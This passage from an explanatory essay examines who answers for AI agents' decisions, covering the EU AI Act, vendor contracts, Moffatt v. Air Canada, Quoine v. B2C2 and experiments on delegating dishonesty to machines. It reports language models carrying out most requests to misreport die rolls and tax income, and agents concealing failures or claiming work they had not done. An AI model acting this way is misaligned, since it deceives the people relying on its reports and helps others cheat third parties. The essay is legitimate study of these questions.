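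Under a sensible rule, the customer would start with the retailer, which took her money and refused her claim. The retailer would owe her an answer even if it could not get one from the software company. It could then demand an explanation from that company, as each party does in Bovens's chains of delegation. If the retailer had gone out of business, she could take the whole question to the software company. If each company answered only for a fixed share, the software company could refuse to answer most of her question because that part belonged to the retailer.

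### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides oversight along similar lines. As Baum and colleagues explain, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, and to use the system as the provider instructs. If these duties applied to the refund agent, the software company would be at fault for an unreadable log, and the retailer for not opening a readable one.

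The EU AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to a system that decides refunds, because the Act's high-risk categories don't obviously include those decisions, though they do include software that screens job applicants. The duties don't apply to anyone yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

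The Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to write an agenda. Baum and colleagues think writing one could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26. Article 14 would still require the provider to build a system that can act on it. They leave open whether the provider should also supply some of the content, such as a default agenda or built-in rules for handing cases to a person. A provider that did so would have to answer for more of the system's direction.

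Article 25 complicates the division because a deployer can legally become a provider, for instance by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues report that lawyers are unsure where that threshold lies, and that writing an agenda might cross it. If it did, a company could acquire a provider's duties by spelling out its goals and limits in detail, but not by leaving the defaults alone. That would give deployers a reason to say as little as possible about what they want their systems to do.

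### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a lawsuit over hiring software is testing whether a vendor can be liable alongside its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them because of characteristics such as age, race, sex and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer. According to Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday*, the court found that the applicants had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent of the employers, who had delegated to its tools the work of screening and recommending candidates. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and refers to the company, not the software. The court allowed the applicants to proceed with disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not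 anyone intended it.

In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for certain applicants over 40 to pursue age-discrimination claims as a nationwide group. In June 2026, it again allowed significant parts of an amended case to continue. It also refused Workday an immediate appeal on one question of age-discrimination law. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday has to pay anything.

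The applicants' theory depends on what the software does. A vendor whose product only stores CVs plays a limited part in hiring, but one whose product scores and ranks applicants has taken over some of the employer's decision. The company that supplied the refund agent looks more like the vendor that ranks applicants, though a court might not extend reasoning from employment law to refunds.

If Workday does turn out to be the employers' agent, an applicant may still be able to bring a claim against the employers over the same rejection. In that respect, the law would make the vendor responsible too, without reducing the employers' responsibility.

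### "Solely responsible"

Mondaq's article on the Workday case separates three questions that companies often treat as one: who can be sued, who controlled the conduct that created the risk, and who agreed to pay. A contract between the software company and the retailer deals mainly with the third.

Suppliers tend to write such contracts in their own favour. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, which covers UK law, uses the example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. The law implies a term that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill, but many contracts replace this with a promise of "good industry practice". Both standards concern how the supplier develops the agent, and neither requires its decisions to be accurate. A supplier that tested its agent carefully could therefore meet either standard even if the agent refused valid claims. Contracts typically also place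 the risk of bad output on the customer, here the retailer.

Some contracts come closer to the distinctions that Baum and colleagues draw. Mondaq's *AI In Commercial Contracts* describes suppliers that accept some responsibility for failures in the platform or model but disclaim failures in how the customer prompted, configured or deployed it. These suppliers also require a person to review the output in business-critical uses. Because the retailer's agent sends out refusals that nobody has read, the retailer might lose its claim against the supplier, even though full automation was the reason it bought the product.

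Meta went further in the commercial terms it planned to introduce on 30 October 2026. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that business customers would be "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and the resulting content. Separate terms require them to cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims that arise from their use of its Business Agents. If such an agent misstated a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop could face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence. National Law Review objects that the business customer has the least insight into how the model behaves, while Meta builds and controls it.

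Meta had paused the new terms indefinitely by late November, according to Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026). It did so after a dispute about its right to collect business customers' content and train AI on it, so the pause doesn't suggest that Meta has changed its mind about who should bear the risk of AI errors.

Moltbook, a Meta-owned social network for AI agents, changed its rules in a similar direction. The original rules described the agents as responsible for what they posted and expected humans to monitor them. AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that under the new terms, agents have no legal standing and users are "solely responsible" for them. This at least puts responsibility on someone who can answer for the agents' actions, but "solely" leaves out whoever trained the model.

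Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes law and contracts as moving in opposite directions. Providers are using contracts to shift responsibility onto their customers, while a bill before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would expose both builders and operators to liability when their agents hack other systems.

### What a contract can move

Contracts can shift the cost from one party to another. Suppose a regulator fines the retailer $500,000 for refusing valid claims, and the contract caps the software company's liability at one year's fees, or $60,000. Even if the model's errors caused every refusal, the retailer bears at least $440,000. Under an indemnity like Meta's, the retailer might also have to pay the software company's lawyers.

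The customer's right to an explanation is different because the retailer and the software company can't sign it away in a contract to which she is not a party. Baum and colleagues, drawing on Kiener, describe answerability as a relation in which certain people have the power to demand reasons. Who has that power depends on whose interests the agenda was meant to protect. The kettle customer has it because the ban on unlawful refusals exists for people like her. If she asks why the software company's model misread her description, the company can't use the words "solely responsible" to avoid answering.

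This is also the legal position, at least for the retailer. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that their technology provider is responsible for wrong output. Ordinary rules on contract, negligence, misrepresentation and consumer protection usually determine who is liable to the customer.

The customer is a party to the retailer's own terms of sale, so the retailer could instead add a clause there saying that she accepts automated refund decisions. Such a clause might affect her legal claim in some places, though consumer law often limits what a seller can exclude. Legal 500 also stresses that changed terms don't bind anyone without proper notice and assent. Even a valid clause would establish only that she had agreed to let software decide. It wouldn't explain why the retailer had let the software refuse refunds without a person reading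 the requests.

A contract can shift some accountability from the user to the provider if the provider also takes on the work. According to Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions*, under standard software terms the provider supplies a platform and the user is responsible for everything done with it. The article proposes terms adapted from outsourcing, in which one company hires another to perform a task. The contract would list what the provider's agents will do, what they may not do, and when a person has to approve an action. For example, the agents might be allowed to offer a repair visit but not a refund. The two companies would in effect write part of the agenda together, and the contract would record what each had agreed to do.

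An agreement with the software company can transfer part of the retailer's duty because the company, unlike its software, can hold one. If the company agreed to inspect a sample of refusals every week, it would answer for the weeks it missed. The retailer would still have to explain why it chose this supplier and how it checked the supplier's work, which would require a contractual right to see the records. Mondaq's article on the Workday case describes a company that asks its vendor why a system rejected a job applicant and finds that it has limited access to the information. A retailer in that position could tell the kettle customer very little, and it would also have to explain why it signed a contract that didn't give it the access it needed.

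## Vague instructions and misplaced blame

A retailer that can't find out how its agent decides claims may be comfortable with that. A manager who asks for a 10% saving without saying where it should come from never has to write "refuse more people", even if she half expects the agent to do it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, September 2025) reports 13 experiments, in four main studies, that tested whether people cheat more when they can ask a machine for a result and leave the method to it.

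### Cheating by dial

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent for each 1 they reported, up to six cents for each 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used this task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

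In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported their die rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report them. The first of these three groups wrote a rule for each number the die could show. The second trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The third set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

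In the second study, which had 801 participants, people in the machine groups could report for themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, whichever kind of machine they had, and the machine figures cover only those people. They may differ from people who chose not to delegate, but the first study, which gave nobody a choice, produced almost the same results. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in who took part.

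| How the participant reported | Honest | Range, first study | Range, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote rules for a machine | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Many people turn down a dishonest profit because they don't want to look dishonest, even to themselves. Someone who tells a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has written down a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit has only asked for more money. The program behind the dial changed rolls at random until they added up to a target between 35 and 60. Asking for a total above 35 therefore required false reports, but the participant never had to say which ones.

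Deniability can't be the whole explanation, because the people who wrote rules had none and still cheated more than those who reported in person, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps writing a rule once feels less dishonest than telling several lies. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the evidence for deniability comes from people's choices rather than their feelings.

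The 15% figure also needs careful interpretation, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. A person who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, and someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported totals instead, so they don't depend on where the line between honest and dishonest falls. But careless choices would raise the totals too, so the direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

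### Asking in ordinary language

In the third study, which is closer to how a manager instructs an agent, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Writing freely meant they could hint at what they wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

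Most people didn't use that room. Going by what the writers said they wanted, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same share as among people who wrote rules. Independent readers judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest, so some writers may have been reluctant to admit what they wanted. Both figures are well below the level of cheating seen with the dial. The retailer's savings target is more like the dial than like most of these instructions, because it sets an amount and leaves the method open.

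People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the two kinds of agent behaved very differently. The researchers recruited 975 people as human agents and offered them a bonus for reporting what the instruction's writer had wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Many still refused when the instruction asked for ten sixes, while the language models nearly always complied. Giving machines the instructions meant for humans, and humans those meant for machines, made no difference.

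A fourth study repeated the comparison using a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Here people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

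If the refund manager told ten clerks to refuse every claim they could, some would probably object or quietly ignore her. She may never have thought of this as a safeguard, but she loses it when she replaces the clerks with software that complies.

### Warnings and newer models

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages. The mildest reminded the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The next pointed out that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strongest stated that "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". Each message appeared either in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's message.

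They ran these tests on 16 January 2025 with GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024. With no warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and the other models each complied with 98%. Any of the warnings mostly stopped GPT-4, the oldest model, from cheating. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, milder warnings placed there also worked for every model except Llama.

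An instruction in the refund agent's settings to treat customers fairly might therefore achieve very little. A ban on refusing legally required refunds is closer to what worked, particularly if the retailer's software repeats it with every claim. People who want their agent to cheat won't add such a ban, so somebody else has to. The ban could help only if the agent recognises that a refusal is unlawful, so the agent that misread the kettle customer's description would still have refused her.

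A search found no independent replications of these experiments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites the experiments and calls for more research on delegation. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) studies a different effect, in which people's preferences stay fixed but the availability of moral AI changes who gains from them. The compliance rates in particular need retesting, because the models they describe are now from almost two to more than three years old.

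*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 somewhat newer agents, though on a different question. Their users gave harmless instructions that didn't encourage lying. When something prevented the agents from finishing a task, they sometimes hid the failure or claimed to have done work they hadn't. So a manager who sets a vague goal may also receive a false report of how the agent met it. She then has a better excuse for not knowing what the agent did, at least until she learns that agents do this.

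### From die rolls to a refund desk

These experiments can't show how often managers use vague targets to get dishonest results. In the die-roll task, nobody could earn more than 35 cents without a false report, and the dial offered a plainly honest setting. A target of cutting refund spending by 10% doesn't necessarily require dishonesty, because the retailer could meet it by catching fraud and duplicate payments. The manager may have set it without thinking of refusing honest customers.

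The participants were also individuals who earned at most 60 cents from the die-roll task and kept the money themselves. A manager gains less directly, perhaps through a bonus, and has far more to lose. She works with lawyers and auditors who may read her instructions, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But people in a company also have ways to stay ignorant that a lone participant lacks. The finance department can set the target while another team configures the agent, and neither has to ask the other how the saving came about. The experiments had no teams, so they can't show whether the deterrents outweigh these opportunities to stay ignorant.

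They also did not test what people do after seeing the results. The refund manager can read the refusals every week and change her instructions.

In a supplementary experiment that may be more relevant to companies, participants chose an agent after looking at its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. A retailer comparing refund agents could likewise buy the one that pays out least without giving a single improper instruction, so it should find out how that agent saves money before signing.

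### Whether delegation reduces punishment

A manager has more reason to delegate a decision to a machine if she will be blamed less for the outcome. Lufthansa's fares rose sharply in 2017 after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested this claim in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

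In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For some the agent was a fellow participant, and for the others it was an algorithm that made about as many mistakes as the participants did. Finally, everyone could raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to €4, setting a separate amount for each combination of choice and outcome.

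After a success, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. After a failure, participants in the machine group gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated and €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own answers. In the human group, the amounts were €0.83 and €0.73, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

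That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. The gap in the machine group was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't establish that the groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of that difference. It makes four comparisons of this kind, and none would remain significant after a common correction for multiple comparisons. The participants also didn't behave as if they expected a machine to protect them. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could also be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers.

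In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) found no advantage for machines in a larger experiment. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 Americans judged them and could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment. Each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

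The judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice. They spent 4.35 points when a person had recommended the selfish choice and 4.33 when GPT-4 had. Following bad advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from a person or GPT-4. Decision-makers who had ignored advice to be generous received more punishment than those without advice, and again the source made no significant difference.

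The judges also divided responsibility between the adviser and the decision-maker on a 100-point scale. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the judges assigned about 38 points to a human adviser and 36 to an AI. People who followed a machine therefore kept slightly more responsibility, the opposite of what Feier and colleagues' work would suggest. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. The judges could also give one party more responsibility only by giving the other less, and Leib and colleagues suspect that this influenced the answers.

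Both findings could be right, because the experiments differ in more than the machine. A person who receives advice still makes the decision, but one who delegates does not. The failures in the German experiment were also honest mistakes, while the American judges were punishing selfishness. Earlier work is mixed too. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which sharing a decision with a machine rather than a person did not significantly change how guilty people felt. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans to advice from algorithms, which suggests that those managers don't see software as the best protection from blame.

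The experiments don't settle what the refund manager owes the customer, because they measured how much people would pay or deduct and gave nobody the chance to ask for reasons. Even if customers are lenient towards companies that use machines, they can still be entitled to an explanation. Feier and colleagues suspect that the leniency they observed is not a considered judgement. They think it makes legal liability more important, because customers may not put enough pressure on companies by themselves.

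### Laundering, outsourcing, sinks and crumple zones

Some people encourage others to look in the wrong place. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call one way of doing so "agency laundering", after the practice of hiding illegal cash among legitimate income. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. He appoints a committee that he knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the angry specialists that the committee decided. On their definition, the refund manager launders her agency if all of the following are true:

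1. She is morally responsible for how the company handles refunds.
2. She gives the agent a part in causing the outcomes.
3. She presents the agent as having qualities that matter morally, such as accuracy or neutrality.
4. This obscures how far she caused the outcomes herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for them.

She would meet all five conditions if she told the kettle customer that "our system assesses every claim objectively" and left out the savings target. She would not meet the last two if she told the customer about the target, admitted that nobody reads the refusals and explained why she had thought this acceptable. Her reasons might still be bad, but the customer could see them and object.

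Rubel and colleagues use two of Uber's practices to show that the definition doesn't condemn every questionable use of software. Uber's app kept drivers working longer by reminding them that they were close to an earnings goal. Some drivers found this manipulative, but it wasn't laundering because the company openly explained the practice. The app also told drivers to expect higher fares at busy times, but those fares disappeared once enough drivers turned up. Uber's chief executive at the time said the market set such fares. Rubel and colleagues consider this laundering because Uber had designed the system that drew the drivers in.

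They also think that a company can launder its agency by appealing to a responsibility gap. A toy manufacturer might say that machine learning made its robot unpredictable and that the company could not have anticipated an injury to a child. This defence directs attention to the robot's behaviour and away from the company's decision to sell an unpredictable robot for use around small children.

A Wisconsin case shows how to keep judges from shifting blame onto software. A judge had sentenced a defendant after consulting a software score that estimated the defendant's risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because independent factors supported it, but it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who consults a score must therefore still have his own reasons for the sentence.

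The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury's term "moral outsourcing" describes a broader habit of placing responsibility for ethical decisions on something external, often an algorithm. People do this when they complain that machines are taking jobs and forget that companies chose to replace their workers. If the kettle customer posts a review about a stupid robot, she is blaming the robot instead of the manager, even if the company hid nothing and did nothing to encourage her.

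In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements such as rule books or computer systems that break the link between the people who make decisions and the people affected by them. Suppose the customer complains to a support chatbot that can only repeat the refusal, and then reaches an employee who can't change it and has nowhere to report it. Even if both freely admit that management set the rules, her complaint never reaches the manager, who goes on believing that the agent works well. An honest explanation would cure laundering, but to fix an accountability sink the retailer has to give complaints a route to someone who can change the agent's instructions.

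In these three cases, people lose sight of whoever gave the direction. In a "moral crumple zone", they blame a human, but the wrong one. Rubel and colleagues summarise Madeleine Elish as arguing that people may wrongly hold a human operator responsible for what a larger technical system did, so that the operator protects the system much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

The retailer could easily create such a position. At a fraud threshold of 40, the agent in the earlier example handed over 270 claims a day. One employee reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would have less than two minutes for each claim, instead of the three it needs. When she approved a dishonest claim, the log would show her name beside the approval, but not who had decided that one reviewer was enough. Rubel and colleagues point out that a company can launder its agency through a person in this position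 just as well as through a machine. The company only has to say that a human checks every doubtful claim.

### What a vague goal adds to its author's account

Suppose one manager tells her agent to refuse any claim with an ambiguous description, and another tells hers only to cut refund spending by 10%. Both agents refuse the kettle claim. The first manager will struggle to defend her rule, because she ordered exactly the kind of refusal that wronged the customer. The second may deserve less blame, since she may not have expected her agent to save money this way.

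But the second manager has more to explain, because her instruction also left the agent free to delay its replies until customers gave up, or to demand evidence few of them could provide. She has to say why she did not rule out these methods and how she would have noticed if the agent had used them. A vague goal can therefore reduce its author's blame for a particular method, but it increases the range of conduct she has to answer for.

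A broad goal isn't always suspect. Like a savings target, "Settle each claim correctly" leaves the method open, but far fewer ways of achieving it would wrong a customer. The author's burden depends on how many harmful methods the goal permits and how strongly it rewards them.

The manager can't list every harmful method in advance, but she can forbid the obvious ones and check the results. A clerk with the same target might have added some of the missing limits from his own sense of fairness. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested rarely did so when people openly asked them to cheat on die rolls, which is a reason to write more limits for software than for staff.

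A manager who kept her instruction vague to avoid knowing how the agent would meet it is more to blame than one who was merely careless. The die-roll experiments give customers and courts reason to ask whether a manager did this, but not to assume it, since many vague instructions are merely careless. If an earlier draft limited refusals and she deleted the limit after seeing what it would cost, that would be much better evidence than the vagueness of the final version.

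## Contracts, prices and promises made by automated systems

Customers see what an agent tells them, but not its manager's instructions. If the agent promises money that those instructions did not allow, someone has to decide whether the company must pay. A small-claims tribunal in Canada decided such a case in February 2024, after an airline's chatbot misdescribed the airline's discount policy.

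### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,640, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. A representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

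In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He wrote that the chatbot, though interactive, was still part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

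A company can be responsible for a statement without owing anyone money for it. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page of its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

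Air Canada lost partly because it gave the tribunal so little information. It did not say what kind of chatbot it used, supply the text of the conditions of carriage it relied on, or offer evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. With records of how it had tested the chatbot, the airline might at least have been able to argue that it took reasonable care.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. The legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used a language model. The decision is good authority for the modest point that a company can't deny responsibility for what its software tells customers, but it does not establish when software can commit a company to a contract.

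### A $400 promise against a $150 cap

Suppose a customer of the online retailer wants to return a $400 television because she doesn't like the picture. The return period ended last week, so she has no right to a refund. Under the $150 rule, the refund agent should pass the case to an employee, but it writes that she will receive the full $400 if she sends the television back. She spends $35 on a courier, and when the television arrives, the payment system blocks the transfer because it exceeds the cap.

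The cap limited what the agent could pay, as the manager had designed it to, but she had set no limit on what it could promise.

If the customer relied on the tribunal's reasoning in Moffatt, she would have to show that the retailer had been careless, and she could claim only what she lost by believing the agent. If the retailer sent the television back, her loss might be just the $35. If the promise formed a contract, the retailer would owe her $400 however carefully it had tested the agent. She has a reasonable case for a contract, since she gave up the television in exchange for the promise.

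When a human clerk makes such a promise, courts apply agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. They begin with actual authority, which covers what the retailer has told the clerk he may do and what he can reasonably understand that to include. A clerk whose manager has told him to ask before paying more than $150 has no actual authority to promise $400 without asking.

A clerk who exceeds his limit may still bind the retailer through apparent authority, which some courts call ostensible authority. This depends on what the retailer has led the customer to believe. A shop that puts a clerk behind a refunds desk suggests to the public that he can settle ordinary refunds, and a limit known only to him and his manager doesn't change that impression. The same reasoning applies by analogy to the AI agent. The retailer put it on its website to handle refunds and told customers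 nothing about a cap, so the agent's promise of a $400 refund would probably bind the retailer. The result could change if a notice in the chat window said that refunds above $150 need an employee's confirmation. It would almost certainly change if the agent had promised $4,000, because no reasonable customer would believe the retailer had authorised that.

A retailer can also adopt an unauthorised promise afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It could write to the customer to confirm the $400, or read the promise and then put the television back on sale. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, and in a fully automated process there may be nobody with that knowledge. If the warehouse software restocks the television before any employee has read the chat, it is hard to argue that the retailer approved the promise, although it can't fairly keep both the television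 and the money. If the manager then finds twenty such promises in the log and lets them stand because they please customers, it is much easier to argue that the retailer approved them.

The comparison with a clerk has a basic flaw, because agency requires both sides to agree. A clerk takes on a duty to follow instructions by accepting the job, but software can't agree to act for anyone. It also doesn't understand its instructions the way a clerk does, so a court that wanted to establish the software's "actual authority" would have to read its settings instead.

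Apparent authority also becomes harder to apply. A clerk can't create it by saying he has permission, because the impression that he has it must come from his employer. If the refund agent writes "I can approve refunds of up to $500", it is unclear whether the agent or the retailer has made the statement. On the tribunal's reasoning, the statement is the retailer's own because it is information on the retailer's website.

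A customer misled by a human clerk may also have a claim against the clerk, who in many legal systems can be personally liable for claiming a power he doesn't have. If a court decided that the refund agent had exceeded its authority, the customer would have no such claim. That is a good reason for courts to hesitate before letting companies rely on limits their customers couldn't see.

None of these difficulties arises when the agent is a company, as in the claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that a software vendor had acted for employers. For software, it may be simpler to treat it as a tool, as Rivers did. The $400 promise is then the retailer's, as if the manager had typed it, and the cap is an internal matter. This usually produces the same result as apparent authority. But it seems to bind the tool's user to the results of every malfunction, including outputs that nobody at the company would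 have approved. Whether the user can get out of such a commitment depends largely on the law of mistake.

### Quoine v. B2C2

The most detailed judgment on that question concerns two trading programs and a price that one programmer had set in advance. B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran in Singapore. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, and it based its prices on the orders other traders had placed on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed almost all of the software, programmed a fallback price of ten bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were ever too few orders to work from. The market rate at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoins for one ether.

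In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed Quoine's own orders on its exchange. Those orders made up about 98% of the exchange's market-making, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. The list of orders thinned out, and B2C2's fallback price took effect. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

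In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. Quoine had relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party from a contract if it made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. The majority thought the doctrine did not apply because the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but had made no mistake about the terms of the trades.

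The majority nevertheless went on to ask what B2C2 had known. This is hard to answer when two programs make a contract overnight, because nobody at either company knows that the contract exists. The majority therefore examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, when he wrote the fallback price into the software, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Later knowledge counts too, so someone who learns of such a mistake before the contract forms, and leaves the program running in order to profit, can't rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

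Boonen therefore had to justify a number he had chosen months earlier. The trial judge accepted that the fallback price kept the software running when it had no other prices to work from. It also protected B2C2 if a trade went through in unusual conditions. Boonen hoped he had kept the price low enough not to trigger the exchange's automatic halt on trading. He had thought a trade at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in detail how one might happen. The judges called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. He took no part in the trades, and the court questioned him about how he had directed the software, much as a customer might question the refund manager about her $150.

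The majority also held the parties to their choice to trade without human review. The parties had not reserved a right to inspect the trades before or after their programs made them. Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found nothing in the contract that entitled Quoine to cancel these trades.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the majority's question required Boonen either to have foreseen these particular trades or to have believed that every trade at his price would be a mistake. The law normally looks at the circumstances in which people make a contract, and Mance saw no reason to ignore them because the parties had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew of that night's events would have thought. The answer was easy, because B2C2's own email the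 next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Mance's test gives the fairer result here, since B2C2 received about 250 times the market price because of somebody else's oversight. But it disadvantages anyone who has relied on a trade before a person looks at it. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had used other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoins B2C2 received. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent a reversal, but in another case such sales might.

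The majority's test seems to reward a programmer for not thinking ahead. Boonen did better in court because he had not considered how a trade at ten bitcoins might come about. The Singapore Court of Appeal limits this advantage by treating deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge and, in some circumstances, by also asking what a reasonable person would have known. Someone who avoids asking what a price is for so that they can deny knowing would therefore gain little.

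It is less clear how the test applies to a system built on a language model. The majority could trace the output back to Boonen because the software did exactly what he had programmed it to do. But no programmer at the retailer or the software company decided that the refund agent should offer $400 for this television. The trial judge expected that the law would have to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

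Part of the reasoning still applies. The majority said that programmers don't have to be prophets, and that the law is concerned with the type of mistake rather than its exact details. The refund manager can expect some excessive promises, just as she can expect some wrongful refusals, and she can learn more from the log once the agent is running.

In the television case, the retailer made the mistake and the customer is a person, so a court can ask what she knew. Boonen's position is closer to that of someone who designs an app for claiming refunds. Suppose the app resubmits each claim in different words until a refund agent offers more than the customer paid. The designer would know that only a malfunction could produce such an offer, and the majority's test would probably release the retailer from it.

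### The UNCITRAL Model Law

Legislators can answer some of these questions in advance. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a state enacts it. The commission published the text with a guide that explains each article (UNCITRAL, 2025).

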